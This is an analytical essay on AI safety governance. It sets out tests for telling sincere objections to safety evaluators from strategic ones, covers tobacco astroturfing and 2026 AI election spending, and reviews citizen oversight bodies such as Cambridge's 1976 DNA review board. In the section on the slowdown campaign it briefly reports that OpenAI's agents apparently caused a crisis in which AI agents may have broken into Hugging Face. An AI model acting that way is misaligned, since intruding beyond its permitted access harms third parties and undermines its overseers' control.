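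Instructions for making a weapon fall somewhere in between, because they are words but not opinions. Critics can point out that officials have misjudged such cases before. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish the code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code was speech, and the government relaxed the rules the next year. Encryption now protects nearly every online payment. The security experts had considered what criminals would gain from it but underestimated its benefits to everyone else. An evaluator who finds that a model helps with dangerous biology could likewise underestimate its value to researchers who would use it to design vaccines. She could make this mistake in weighing benefits against risks without any political bias.

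Developers can separate the review of speech from the review of dangers such as biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe dangers it tests for before release, but kept biological weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the confusion arises because companies use the word "safety" both for refusing to tell an offensive joke and for refusing to help make nerve gas. Someone who has often met the first kind of refusal and never the second can easily believe that safety testers are censors.

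## How to tell a sound objection from a strategic one

Whether an objection is right is a separate question from why someone makes it. An objection is strategic if the speaker makes it because it serves their interest, whatever its merits, so calling it strategic doesn't answer it. The broadband industry could have been right about net neutrality even though its campaign produced millions of fake comments, and many people who took laetrile sincerely believed in it but were wrong.

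Motive still matters to an institution that has to respond to an objection. A critic who sincerely objects to evaluators working in secret will probably be happier once they publish more, while one who wants the evaluators gone will search the new documents for the next complaint. An institution also has to take some claims on trust, such as how many people share a grievance, and a speaker with money at stake has more reason to exaggerate. Responding also takes time, and a company that earns more for every month a rule is late benefits from a year of consultation even if it loses the argument.

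### Five tests

Five questions help to separate the two kinds of objector:

1. Would the proposed remedy give the public more say?
2. Does the speaker hold companies' decisions to the same standard?
3. Would any reform of the review satisfy the speaker?
4. Does the speaker disclose who pays and who organises?
5. If the speaker claims to know what people want, do people say the same?

If the complaint is that the public has no say, the obvious remedy is to give it one. The public debate that Lazar and Nelson asked for would have given more people a say. Marc Andreessen's remedy in 2023 would have left the decisions with companies, so nobody who had been excluded would have gained a say.

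One way to check whether a speaker really objects to unelected power is to ask whether the objection also applies to AI companies. Nobody elected the evaluators or the executives who release the models. The speaker may have a reason for treating them differently, such as that a company selling a chatbot forces nobody to use it, and that reason can be debated. Someone who never mentions the executives is probably objecting to something other than unelected power.

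A complaint about how a review works implies that a better review would be acceptable. A critic who thinks METR has too many friends at Anthropic should prefer a tester with no friends there. If the critic raises a new complaint each time someone resolves the last one, the stated complaints are probably not the real objection.

Disclosure matters because politicians treat the number of people who object as evidence of public opinion. A senator who receives a thousand letters learns something about her state if each writer decided to write, but not if one company paid for the letters. Most honest speakers lose little by saying who pays them. The exceptions are people who could lose their jobs for speaking.

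The last question applies only to speakers who claim to represent the public, since someone who openly disagrees with most people isn't misleading anybody. Anyone who says ordinary Americans are tired of safety rules has to explain why 86% of them favoured independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll.

### Smokers' rights groups

The American cigarette companies left the fullest record of manufactured popular opposition. Researchers can search more than 80 million pages of the industry's once-secret documents. By the late 1980s, local campaigns for smoke-free laws were winning and the companies had little credibility with the public, so R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris set up "smokers' rights" groups. Reynolds's field coordinators recruited members, held meetings, and handed out petitions, letters to newspapers and a script for phoning politicians.

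In 1993 Philip Morris planned the National Smokers Alliance with its public relations firm, Burson-Marsteller. The Alliance presented itself as independent, but Philip Morris supplied almost all its money, and its president had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller. Many of the smokers who joined such groups were real, and no doubt some of them hated having to smoke outside, but the companies misled people about who had organised them.

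The groups did little to stop local smoking bans. The companies phased the groups out by the early 2000s, and by then had found other partners. In 1990 Tim Hyde, who directed Reynolds's field operations, proposed building coalitions around "the issue-cluster of freedom, choice and privacy", with a local wing and an intellectual wing in Washington and New York. Another Reynolds coordinator later explained that anti-tax groups were natural allies because nobody had to defend tobacco to them.

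Between 1991 and 2002, tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave at least $5.3 million to Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group. Philip Morris gave it $400,000 to organise grassroots pressure on wavering Democrats over President Clinton's health plan, which would have raised the cigarette tax by 75 cents a pack.

When the FDA began to consider regulating nicotine, Philip Morris planned to secretly direct "a broad non-tobacco-based attack on the many failings of the FDA". In 1995 Citizens for a Sound Economy ran radio advertisements called "Death by Regulation", which accused the agency of letting patients die by approving drugs too slowly. Sam Peltzman had made a serious version of that argument in 1973, and many AIDS activists had made it in 1988. Philip Morris had a bad motive for spreading the argument, but the FDA still had a duty to patients to answer it.

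### What AI money paid for in 2026

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can accept unlimited donations to campaign for or against candidates independently. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The rival Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic.

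Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts all outside spending on congressional races at $3.69 billion, so the AI money was about 2% of the total. In *The AI Factions* (2026), Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, counts $44.4 million spent by supporters of regulation and $27.9 million by the industry.

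The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending did not produce a nominee who opposed regulation.

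The advertisements against Bores used anti-elitist language. One from Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic voters, claimed that he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at the data company Palantir by building technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. City & State (2026) reported that his time at Palantir overlapped with its ICE contract, but Bores denied working on it, and his campaign called the advertisement defamatory. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's main donors, and an organisation that sincerely objected to people making money from Palantir would have had trouble accepting his donations.

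Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", and for another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's money supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, with messages to suit each party's voters. The sponsors cared about AI rules, but none of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

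This resembles the cigarette company's plan to attack the FDA without mentioning tobacco, but super PACs have to report their donors, so anybody could look up who was paying. Public First Action is less open because nonprofits of its type don't have to disclose donors or spending. Anthropic announced its gifts, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from using them on elections, but outsiders can't easily check this. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action passed more than $24 million to its super PACs.

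Paying influencers is closer to the smokers' groups. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (WIRED, May 2026) reported that marketing agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the pro-industry group Build American AI's message about the threat from China. Viewers who trust a lifestyle blogger's opinions have a right to know that someone paid for this one.

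This spending seems to have changed few minds. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general election races, and an analyst at the watchdog Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked their data centres. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered.

### Campaigning against the companies

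People who want stricter control of AI also use anti-elitist language. Gage calls one group of them "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI industry employees and from teachers' and professors' unions. It and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, campaigned against a total of 10 candidates in the general election, all of whom lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

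themayadecline's *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, sets out a strategy that treats AI safety as a fight against corporate power like those that unions have fought. The author managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance. The post argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also cut the companies' profits, so campaigners shouldn't expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally. This is too simple, since a rule can cost a whole industry money and still help the company that finds it easiest to follow. But the post openly states the interest it attributes to the companies, and it applies the argument to Anthropic as well as to those that oppose regulation.

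Populist campaigning can also be strategic. Gage writes in another edition of *The AI Factions* that the populists regard present harms such as job losses and deepfakes as both legitimate concerns and "organizing gateways" to bigger demands about wealth and power. Political coalitions often work this way, and it is honest as long as people who join because of the present harms can see the bigger demands.

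In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the AI safety movement should not try to create popular support, because a movement built with outside money would make existing support look fake. John Sherman, who came to AI safety from outside and makes videos about the risk for a general audience, replied that "some small group in SF" had no right to decide who talks about the danger to his children. Here the anti-elitist argument comes from someone who wants more control of AI. Leicht answered that he welcomed anyone who wanted to take part and objected only to people building the movement strategically.

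Leicht is right that hidden sponsors can discredit sincere supporters. But somebody organises every large movement, and ACT UP was no less genuine for having planned its protests. A better test is whether the organisers are open about who they are. Public First Action announced in July 2026 that it would spend $15 million to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, so conservatives could take that into account when judging its message (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First of hiding its origins in effective altruism behind right-wing figures such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. If that is true, the group fails the test, though Bannon and Beck can still mean what they signed.

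Leicht gives a clearer example of a strategic campaign by safety advocates. A draft federal law offered real safety rules in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan over the draft. There were decent reasons to reject the bargain, but Leicht writes that the advertisements left out the safety rules and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings.

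### Was the slowdown campaign coordinated?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a warning about AI, and his posts announcing it drew 173 million views. Critics soon alleged that somebody had planned the whole wave of alarm. Wang (2026) makes the fullest case in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published by the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, which describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

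The evidence is mostly about timing and connections. Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to his campaign. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter in which AI company employees asked for a slower pace. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy. Longview had by then received $17.9 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a Public First committee.

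This shows that some of the organisers knew each other, shared beliefs and had backers in common. The two nonprofits' help was never secret, since the letter itself acknowledged it. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley joined Longview, and is not evidence of what Hedley was doing in 2026. Wang also counts the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, where Adler once worked, as an effective altruist, but the institute exists to promote technological progress and is an unlikely source of a plot to slow it down. Above all, a premeditated campaign needed a crisis, and OpenAI's own agents caused this one. Nobody has shown that the campaigners had any part in the attack.

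Planned publicity is more plausible. Émile Torres, a critic on the left with no wish to help the industry, also thought the attention to Coxon's resignation looked coordinated (*AI Safety, Explained*, 2026). Most people who leave a job to warn the public would be wise to call some journalists and allies first. Planning the publicity would have been deceptive only if Coxon or the others had said things they didn't believe or hidden a payment.

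Industry supporters seem to have been at least as organised. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or criticising METR. All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts linked to the White House, Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm and other industry groups. Some heavy posters, such as the radio host Mike Adams, had no known industry ties.

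Johnston, who campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, searched for hostile posts but did not run the same analysis on posts supporting safety rules. His method can detect linked accounts making the same arguments at the same time, but not whether anyone told them to. Wang's evidence has the same weakness. Both sides have organisers and donors, but this doesn't help establish whether AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

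### Six cases

The table applies the tests to four critics of expert review and to two groups that campaign for stricter rules. For these two groups, the question about reform is whether any rule on the companies would satisfy them.

| Speaker | More say for the public | Same standard for companies | A reform would satisfy them | Funding and organisation disclosed | Claims about the public fit the polls |
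|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Leading the Future | No | No | No sign of it | Donors yes, but advertisements often hide the subject | No |
| David Sacks, on METR and the "psyop" | Partly, through juries | Partly, through product liability | No, he opposes an approval regime | Mostly | No |
| Jeremy Howard, on licensing | Partly | Yes | Yes, rules on deployment | Yes | Makes few |
| Gyges, on METR | Probably | Yes | Yes, an overseer with real authority | Unclear | Makes none |
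| Public First | Yes, through legislation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Guardrails Alliance | Yes | Yes | Only for a while | Yes | Mostly |

Some of these entries are debatable. Andreessen did attack chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition, but he didn't object to their deciding alone what to release. Guardrails Alliance gets "only for a while" because its adviser expects a struggle lasting decades after the first law passes. That may be realistic, since the technology will keep changing, but it also means that companies can't expect a concession to end the dispute. One of Leicht's readers compared such movements to the Brexit campaign, whose leaders made new demands after they had won and blamed elites for thwarting them.

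Public First does better than Howard on the tests, although its largest known donor would gain from a law that made rivals pay for safety testing. The tests can't detect a private interest that coincides with a popular demand, and a speaker who does well on them can still be wrong. Howard seems entirely sincere, but his case for releasing powerful models still depends on whether defenders would keep up with attackers.

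### Where the tests go wrong

Sincere libertarians do badly on these tests, because someone who thinks that no official should decide what adults may use will reject every reform of the review and propose no new public body. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes this kind of objection, arguing that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. Readers may disagree with it but have no grounds to assume that somebody paid for the opinion.

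The tests could easily mislead here. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 objectors are strategic, and that 80% of the strategic ones and 30% of the sincere ones would reject any reform. Then 16 strategic and 24 sincere objectors fail that test, so a person who fails it is still more likely to be sincere. If another test worked equally well and independently, about 13 strategic and 7 sincere objectors would fail both, and it would be reasonable to suspect someone who did. But a libertarian fails several tests for the same reason, so those failures are barely more evidence than one.

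The question about companies is more useful for judging libertarians. A libertarian who opposes subsidies and government favours for AI companies, as well as safety review, is applying a principle. Another good sign is admitting an unwelcome result, as Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute did when he concluded that the Right to Try law he had supported had failed.

Many speakers have more than one motive. In 1988 Philip Morris gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a three-year grant of $75,000 a year for its work on civil liberties in the workplace, according to a letter quoted in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?*. Together with the ACLU, the company also played a key part in creating a New Hampshire law that protected smokers. The company wanted customers, and the ACLU wanted employers to stay out of their workers' private lives. The money didn't make the ACLU's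 argument any better or worse, but legislators should have known about the grant when they weighed the ACLU's support. Andreessen's case is similar. He was attacking AI regulation two years before he gave Leading the Future $25 million, and he probably both believes what he says and expects to profit from it.

Dishonest speakers can also learn the tests. A public relations firm could easily add a citizens' panel to its client's proposal or name a reform that it knows will never happen. It is harder to fake a record of criticising the client's own industry, or to hide donors whom the law requires a committee to report. The second and fourth tests are therefore the most reliable against a skilled opponent.

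Reviewers can call an objection "strategic" to avoid answering it. Some critics of the AI safety world sound like Sacks but want roughly the opposite. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to eccentrics paid to worry about dogs flying drones, and prefers the slow, boring process by which aviation experts wrote the real rules for drones. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take the lead from a movement he thinks has grown too close to the companies. A reviewer who assumed the industry was behind every complaint about insiders would dismiss both critics, who want tighter control of the industry.

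Reviewers who correctly suspect an objector's motives may ignore a good objection as a result. The unions that demanded a hearing on the Fermi 1 reactor had their own reasons for opposing private nuclear plants, so the Atomic Energy Commission could truthfully have called their objection strategic. But the commission's own advisers doubted the reactor's safety, and the unions were asking for an open examination of it.

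## How safety institutions can answer the objection

An institution that accepts an objection still has to decide which part of its review to change. The unions that opposed Fermi 1 wanted an open hearing, and adding better engineers to the advisory committee would not have given them one. Different valid complaints about AI review also need different remedies, and every remedy has drawbacks.

| Sound complaint | Remedy | Main cost |
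|---|---|---|
| Nobody authorised the reviewers | A legal mandate | Years of legislation, then exposure to political control |
| Outsiders can't check the findings | Published reasons and evidence | Staff time, and the risk of revealing dangerous or valuable details |
| Reviewers are too close to the companies | Conflict-of-interest rules | Fewer qualified reviewers in a small field |
| Reviewers depend on interested donors | Taxes, or a levy the companies can't control | Higher prices or taxes, and a budget that politicians can cut |
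| People can't challenge a decision | A right of appeal | Delay and legal bills |
| Reviewers are alike and make value judgments for others | Lay members | Months of members' time, and reliance on whoever briefs them |
| A technical finding hides a decision about acceptable risk | Separate bodies for measuring risk and accepting it | Duplication, and two bodies that can blame each other |

### How the remedies work

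Safety institutions first need a legal mandate, because good procedures can't replace one. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, whose procedures can make the company's decisions fairer but can't justify the company setting rules for so many people. Abiri wants rules for AI to come from institutions whose authority the public already recognises. However, he uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, and a regulator could win that belief through charm without ever finding a fault.

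In the United States, a mandate now carries a particular risk because the president can probably dismiss the people who hold it. Congress could limit the damage by writing the grounds for blocking a model into law and letting courts check the reviewer's reasons, though more specific grounds would go out of date sooner.

Publishing reasons lets competent critics find mistakes, as Senator Anderson intended when he made the reactor advisers publish their reports. Abiri also cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when an authority explains itself. But in experiments that Peter Esaiasson and colleagues published in 2019, people's views of a decision depended much more on whether they liked the outcome than on how officials had reached it. Reviewers should still publish their evidence, but they shouldn't expect it to do much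 to win over people who wanted the opposite result.

Safety institutions could adopt conflict-of-interest rules like those for accountants, but strict rules could leave too few qualified reviewers. If only 30 people can test a model for some rare danger, and half of them have ties to its developer, a strict rule leaves 15 to do every review of that company. The institution would have to train people from other fields, which takes time and money.

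Company funding is less of a problem if the companies can't choose who gets it. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, five times the budget of the US government's testing centre. The developer would have to pay whether or not it liked the reports. A hostile government could still cut the levy.

Companies should be able to appeal when a reviewer blocks their model, and people exposed to the risk should be able to appeal when a reviewer approves one. Someone other than the original reviewer has to hear the appeal, and a deadline would limit the kind of delays that made some nuclear hearings so expensive.

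Since 2002, after the scandal over mad cow disease, the European Union has separated assessing food safety risks from deciding whether to accept them. The European Food Safety Authority assesses a substance, and the Commission and the member states decide whether to allow it. In 2023 the authority found no critical concern that should stop farmers using the weedkiller glyphosate. The member states couldn't reach the required majority for or against renewing its licence, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. The system made it clear that politicians were responsible for the decision, but several governments avoided making it by abstaining.

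### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join a gene from one organism to the DNA of another, often a gut bacterium. Scientists disagreed about whether an altered bacterium could escape and make people ill. In June a local weekly put the dispute on its cover, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing. Vellucci had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for a car park, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. He warned that scientists might make something that would turn on its creator.

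Vellucci was a populist with a grudge, but his legal argument was sound. Most discussion had treated gene-splicing as a danger either to humanity in general or to laboratory workers. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute, credits Vellucci and his colleagues with treating it as a public health question for the city. Massachusetts towns had long had the power to stop activities that might cause sickness, so the council could act against two universities that were used to regulating themselves. After a second crowded hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a review board.

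The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents "from different walks of life" as members and explained why in a letter put before the city council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of biologists because they were the ones disagreeing, and he doubted that he could find any without a settled opinion.

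His list had nine people. Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, was the first chairman, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, later took over. The others were Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor; Mary Nicoloro, who was active in a neighbourhood committee; Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital; William LeMessurier, a structural engineer; John Brusch, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases; Constance Hughes, a nurse and social worker; and, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science. They were lay people in that none had done biological research, as Cambridge Day puts it, but several knew a lot about disease or about how to read a technical argument.

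Sullivan let the board hire consultants and request laboratory plans, and it could ask the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for reports. It had two months to report but took more than four, meeting twice a week. Its members questioned experts from both sides, like a jury with the power to cross-examine. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile the scientists set up street stalls and invited councillors into their laboratories, which they might not have done if their research had been going ahead.

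In December the board reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder. Vellucci asked the council to extend the halt by 90 days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. On 7 February 1977, Vellucci's amendment to ban the research failed, and he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

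The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines binding in the city and added to them:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, and test whether altered organisms resisted common antibiotics.
- Experiments at the second-highest level of physical containment, called P3, had to use bacteria weakened so that they would be unlikely to survive outside.
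- Each university's safety committee needed a technicians' representative and at least one member from the community with no ties to the university.
- Universities had to try to detect whether the bacteria had survived in their workers' intestines, and report any unusual illness to the city.
- A new city committee reviewed every project, inspected laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations.
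- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure, and the city banned the most dangerous class of experiments outright.

The halt was a major reason this worked. Harvard could not build first and argue later, as the company behind Fermi 1 had, so its scientists had a strong incentive to explain themselves to a board that included a nun and an engineer. The board also had to decide only whether the work might harm public health in Cambridge, not whether moving genes between species broke God's law, which some opponents believed it did. It had detailed federal rules to start from, and the council adopted nearly everything it proposed.

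The success of Cambridge's citizen review board on recombinant DNA should not be exaggerated. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument as well as the evidence, and one case can't show which of the two persuaded the board. The board's verdict has held up well, since the feared epidemics never came and the NIH later relaxed its rules. But the geneticist George Church, who worked at Harvard at the time, points out that almost all of the debate was about accidents and that the participants ignored bioterrorism. Ordinary citizens are no more likely than experts to notice a danger that nobody mentions. The halt also delayed the researchers by seven months.

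In 1981 Cambridge stopped approving each project and began issuing permits to laboratories that met its standards, according to Cambridge Day. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) shows that the federal guidelines still bind everyone who does this work there. The Science History Institute counts more than 250 biotechnology companies in the city today. Lay oversight evidently didn't keep them out, though Harvard and MIT would probably have drawn them anyway.

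### A lay majority written into law

Britain has put a contested science under a permanent, lay-controlled regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which has licensed fertility clinics and research on human embryos since 1991. The law that created it followed a 1984 report by a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, who thought doctors and scientists shouldn't be left to regulate this work themselves.

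The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors, or people who work with embryos or fund embryo research. Of the other members, at least a third but fewer than half must come from those professions. On an authority of twelve, that means four professionals and eight lay members, including the chair and deputy chair. The professionals can explain the science but can't outvote everyone else. Outside specialists review applications for research, so a lay member doesn't have to judge a laboratory method alone.

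Parliament kept the biggest value judgments for itself. For example, it banned research on embryos more than 14 days old, and the authority can't license an exception. Scientists developed a way to prevent some inherited diseases by using mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce its energy) from a second woman's egg, and an expert panel began reviewing the safety evidence in 2011. The authority consulted the public, and in 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow the treatment. The authority licensed one clinic in 2017 and approves patients case by case. Researchers reported the first eight births in 2025.

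Britain's regulation of mitochondrial donation is the clearest working example of separate bodies for measuring and accepting a risk, and it took six years from the first safety review to the licence. That is bearable for a treatment that would help perhaps 150 families a year in Britain, but several generations of frontier models would be released in that time. Ministers appoint the members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, who are unelected, like METR's staff, but have a mandate because Parliament wrote their terms and can change them. The government planned to abolish the authority in 2010 but kept it after a consultation. Clinics' fees fund most of its work, but this has damaged its independence less than a critic might expect because clinics can't choose a different regulator.

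### Do assemblies convince people who weren't there?

A citizens' assembly, a lay panel chosen by lottery to resemble the population, answers the objection more fully than a lay majority because nobody picks the members for their views. People who take part often come to trust the process, but for AI it matters more whether the millions who don't take part accept the result.

The largest real test was in British Columbia, where 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and recommended a new one by an overwhelming majority. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required. Surveys suggested that people who knew the proposal came from ordinary citizens were more likely to back it. In a second referendum in 2009, when the assembly had faded from public memory and a better-funded campaign opposed the change, support was 39%. The assembly's reputation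 could plausibly explain no more than that drop of almost 19 points, and its true effect was probably much smaller.

A better-controlled study comes from Oregon, where since 2010 panels of about two dozen voters have examined some ballot measures for several days, and the state has printed their conclusions in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. In an online experiment, John Gastil and colleagues showed the first panel's statement on longer prison sentences to a random selection of participants, and it changed what they knew and how they intended to vote. But the measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, though 21 of the panel's 24 members opposed it, and many voters had never heard of the panel.

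In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave 3,102 Belgians different accounts of how a decision had been made. Compared with an ordinary decision by politicians, a citizens' assembly raised political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered it when the government rejected them. The case was invented, so the study can't show how long either effect would last. The results suggest that an institution that doesn't intend to follow an assembly's recommendations would be better off not holding one.

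In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but he later dropped or weakened many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The convention cost over €5 million, more than half of what the US testing centre spends in a year.

### An assembly to set the pace

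The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed an assembly for AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace. They start from the problem that his rivals could agree with him and still keep racing, which they compare to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but the stag escapes if one of them leaves to chase a hare, so hunters will stay if they trust the others to.

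Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it believes there is more than a 40% chance that the other will. Landemore and Tang argue that this level of trust requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but they can't reassure a rival government while the laboratories hire them and define the risk thresholds. The witness would be an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

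The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 12, each country will race whatever it believes about the other, so a witness won't help. The American government sometimes talks as if it faces these payoffs. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

A global assembly is practical to run. Democracy Without Borders (2026) describes one on food and climate this year, in which 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories met online twice a week for seven weeks. But if seats followed population, a 105-seat assembly would have about 18 members each from India and China and four from the United States, and Congress would be unlikely to let it decide how fast American companies develop AI. An assembly independent of governments would also have no mandate from them. It would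 be most useful as an adviser, telling governments what level of risk informed people from many countries consider tolerable and leaving the decision to national legislatures. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made the general case for choosing citizens at random before any laboratory was asking for a slower pace.

### What became of earlier public input

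In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow, and trained a model on the answers. That model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more acceptable. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself. Meanwhile, the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users what they did with AI and what they hoped for from it. The survey was useful market research, but it gave respondents no power over the rules.

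Landemore advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which picked its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, and she says it fell far short of what the company could support. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and made some changes. Meta's one-off forums involved the most people. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and it held two smaller forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024.

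None of these schemes included a question about whether a company should release a model, and in each one the company decided what to do with the answers. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* calls public deliberation inside laboratories promising but constrained, which seems about right. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework of "democracy levels". Such a scale would at least stop a company from using the same word for a survey and a binding vote.

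Landemore nevertheless wants to start with the companies, because only they can reach a billion people quickly. In her plan, AI models would first consult the public worldwide and, within months, draft a short statement of what people want AI to do and never do. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly would follow if time allowed. She admits that the first draft would come from an unrepresentative group and that the models might distort it. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some were more secular or individualist than any country surveyed. Asking the companies to run a consultation about their own power is also awkward. Her later proposal with Tang handles this better because it requires independence from the laboratories.

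Governments have hardly done better. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied AI consultations in three countries. They sorted the respondents into groups and looked for signs that officials had used their comments.

| | Responses | Population per response | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 510 | About 52,000 | Reported on the comments and set up a temporary group of experts |
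| United States, 2024 | 326 | About 1 million | Published a report that did not show how the comments had influenced it |
| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | About 700,000 | Published a final plan with the same structure as the draft |

The American notice had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment and didn't attach the draft to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The final plan came out six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, but it didn't show any resulting changes.

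Australia did the most to answer the objection. It held roundtables and an online meeting for 345 people, and its report matched some of the public's concerns with planned measures. But one of its responses was to appoint more experts. People may have asked for this, since Americans told Navigator's pollsters they wanted something similar.

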